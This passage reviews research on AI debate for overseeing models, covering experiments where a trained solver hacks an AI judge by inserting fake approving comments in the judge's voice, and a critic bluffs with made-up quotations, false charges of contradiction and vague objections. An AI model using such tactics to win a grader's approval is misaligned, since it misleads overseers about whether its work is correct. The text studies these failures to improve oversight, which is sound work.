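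Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions in the voice of Bob or the judge, approving of her reasoning. About 90% of her solutions included such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished before lunch. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice notices that any selection of letters 1 to 7 could still be on the pile, assumes that letter 9 is always typed next, and answers 2⁷, or 128. But letter 9 might already be finished, or might arrive during the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct answer is 704.

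Alice's solution included an imaginary Bob who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic. The real judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer. A real critic could have refuted it by asking when letter 9 arrives.

Techniques without a trained opponent didn't prevent this kind of hacking. When the researchers made Alice set out her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. When they had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, Alice hacked the judge even faster. They also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning maths did, possibly because the same trick works on many problems.

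### Bluffs and false charges of contradiction

With Bob present, Alice didn't learn to impersonate the judge, but she still took shortcuts. She also occasionally declared a problem flawed, although the researchers had told her that every question was solvable. This resembles the evasive reply in the OpenAI team's example, where a debater says a claim is framed wrongly.

Early in training, Bob often admitted that a solution was correct. Later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because he got no reward for conceding. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to complain about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers could be complex. These complaints won him some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

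In one transcript, Bob accuses Alice of contradicting herself when she hasn't. The problem is to find when three expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. Alice uses the rule that the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two, and says she will check the case where the first term is zero separately. She later does so and rules it out. Bob objects that she restricted the rule to non-zero first terms and then applied it to everything.

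The judge worked through both cases and rejected the charge. The honest debater's two statements look inconsistent to a reader who hasn't followed the algebra, so a human judge would also have to work through both cases or risk punishing her for a contradiction she didn't make.

A weaker judge was easier to bluff. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that couldn't reason privately and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Bob easily swayed this judge by making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, her accuracy nearly matched what she achieved with the standard judge, but she also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob of misconduct.

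Bob could also criticise a solution without making any claim about it, which left Alice with nothing to refute. In one debate he told the judge to look carefully at how Alice had calculated a derivative but didn't say what was wrong. One of the prompts the researchers tried had recommended doing this if he couldn't find a mistake. Alice replied that her calculation was standard and correct, and the judge, who had gone through her result, agreed.

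The researchers didn't count evasions, new points or changed positions in their transcripts, and their format gives debaters little opportunity for any of these. Alice can't replace her answer, Bob writes only once, and neither can question the other. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a critic can stop a solver from hacking an AI judge, but almost none about whether debaters in a longer exchange would learn to argue evasively.

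It does suggest that finding the truth is easier to learn than explaining it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for leading the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

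### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic can also hack the judge, as Bob did with long criticisms before the researchers imposed word limits. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way, also on maths and with a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and this hacking got worse during training.

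Wells and colleagues used a smaller model than Kenton and colleagues, and easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. They limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

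Easy problems give a critic more reason to invent objections. A critic who raises only real errors can win at most 5% of debates if Alice is right 95% of the time, but up to 30% if she is right 70% of the time. The easiness of the problems may be only part of the explanation, however, because limiting the model's reasoning would have made it less accurate and left more real errors to find. The experiments also used different models and training methods, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

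A solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they paired the weakened judge with a Bob instructed to mislead it. Bob invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed him, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as usual. She could still get more reward by being right, even though the judge often failed to give it. Rising accuracy in the trained model therefore isn't evidence that the judge sees through the debaters' tactics.

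### How much later turns matter to AI judges

Evasion usually happens in the later turns of a debate, when someone has to answer an objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests how much these turns contribute, without any training. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. Both then argued for their positions over two rounds and could respond to each other. A weaker model read the whole exchange and judged the answer.

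In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges, debate clearly improved the judge's verdicts compared with hearing only the proposer, mainly because the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference either. A single criticism gave the judges nearly all the benefit of a full debate and used fewer resources. If AI judges get so little from later turns, a debater who dodges an objection in one of them may go unpunished, because the judge's decision doesn't rely on that exchange. The result doesn't establish this, since the judge could see the whole problem and check the answer directly. Replies to objections might matter much more on a question the judge couldn't check.

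Rebuttals did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that their critic had learned to bluff, which gave Alice something to correct, whereas the untrained critics could simply agree with the proposer. Rebuttals may therefore become more valuable as training makes critics less honest. The prospect of a rebuttal might also discourage critics from learning to bluff, an effect that can't be detected in a test without training.

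In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the transcripts show that the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once it had spoken, the judge checked answers much less often and summarised the disagreement instead. Five pairings are too few to show that these conditions always matter, but a human judge could easily make the same mistake by weighing what each debater says without checking the disputed step.

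### Errors that debaters can predict

A debate can cope with judges' random errors by asking more people, but this doesn't fix systematic errors, because the additional people make them too. Irving has agreed that systematic errors could break prover-estimator debate.

A protocol can tolerate some systematic errors if they are rare and the argument doesn't depend on any one judgment. Suppose people are wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The rules could let Bob pick up to 1% of all possible questions and change the human answers to them. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers he changes. She could do this with several independent lines of support, but not with an argument that depends on a single judgment.

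Bob can't list millions of questions in advance. Instead, as in cross-examination, the protocol would ask a saved copy of Bob about one question at a time, to see whether it is on his list. Doing this for a random sample would show whether Bob is claiming more than 1% of the questions.

This protection depends on which questions the 1% error rate covers. If people get 1,000 out of 100,000 ordinary questions wrong, trained debaters could steer every debate towards those 1,000. A judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions would then be wrong in every debate. The protection therefore requires that debaters can't predict where judges fail. Debaters don't need an explicit theory of the judge's weaknesses to find the questions the judge gets wrong, because training rewards them for ending up on those questions.

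Debate makes this hard to prevent because it relies on the debaters to choose which point to pursue. In the OpenAI team's recursive format, for instance, the dishonest debater could pick the objection that decided the debate. A developer can record which questions trained debaters send to judges, but measuring how often judges get them wrong requires knowing the right answers. Teams of experts with more time could answer some of these questions, but probably not the ones where debate is most needed.

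Bob's veto could also be too strong. If he sees the main question before making his list, he can use his whole 1% on the few judgments that bear on it, and even a sound argument might fail. Lowering the limit would let more true answers through but protect against fewer human errors.

### Juries and shared mistakes

A jury of several judges would protect against errors its members don't share. Suppose a misleading argument has a 10% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others. It would fool a majority of three judges 2.8% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time. A debater training against a jury would have to find arguments that work on people with different knowledge and habits, which should be harder than finding one person's weakness.

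The calculation fails if the same arguments fool everyone, and training selects for those arguments. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on school maths problems, using its own judgments of its answers as the reward. There was no opponent, and the model had to answer without reasoning at length. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%.

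Zhou then showed the answers to a panel of three models from different developers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. If the three had made independent mistakes, they would have agreed on about 497 of the wrong answers after training, but they agreed on 581. Using the panel's verdicts as the reward didn't solve the problem.

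The paper also gives a mathematical reason. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, the same is true of any panel of these judges in which an extra vote for an answer never turns acceptance into rejection. A wrong answer that looks plausible enough to convince every judge will therefore convince the panel, whether it requires a majority or a unanimous vote.

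This doesn't rule out juries of human judges, who may differ from each other more than language models do. The panel also didn't hear an opponent, who might have pointed out the errors. But a developer can't assume that ten judges provide ten independent checks. They would do so only if they made different mistakes on arguments from trained debaters, and good agreement on ordinary debates wouldn't show whether they did.

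Making judges more independent of the answer worked much better than adding judges. A judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer all along. Human judges could do the same with small steps in a debate, such as testing whether a number is prime, but not with the whole question, because debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer.

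### When people carry out checks wrongly

Even a well-chosen check gives the wrong result if the person doing it makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how many checks someone needs before accepting a claim, allowing for such mistakes. The analysis covers a person questioning a single AI system, but a debate judge who checks disputed steps faces the same problem.

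The paper's example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI system's timetable has any clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the timetable. If the timetable breaks one of ten requirements, each random check misses the problem 90% of the time, even when done correctly.

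Let q be the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c the chance that the person executes it correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). If q is 0.9 and the organiser executes the check correctly 99% of the time, this is 1 − 0.99 × 0.1, or 90.1%. The chance that a faulty timetable would pass 29 checks is then below 5%.

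Extra checks also give a sound timetable more chances to fail by mistake. The table shows what the method can guarantee when the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a faulty timetable, assuming the AI system always supplies the right records.

| Chance of doing each check correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a sound timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 3% |
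| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 99.9% | 29 | 97% |

A person who makes a mistake in one check out of ten can still avoid accepting false claims, but may reject nearly all the true ones. Checks that expose errors more often would help because fewer would be needed. Breaking a check into smaller parts makes each part easier but adds more chances for mistakes, so it helps only if the person becomes reliable enough on each part to offset the added chances.

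Random selection stops the AI system from steering the organiser away from the clash. The organiser can still follow up on anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. If half of the checks are random, the guarantee requires about twice as many checks.

The figure for the person's reliability must also hold no matter what the AI system replies. An organiser who compares times correctly in 99% of ordinary cases might do much worse when a reply is designed to confuse, and a system trained to win acceptance would learn to write such replies. The guarantee therefore holds only if judge hacking is already limited. The paper's simulations use a second language model as the checker, so they don't estimate how reliable people would be.
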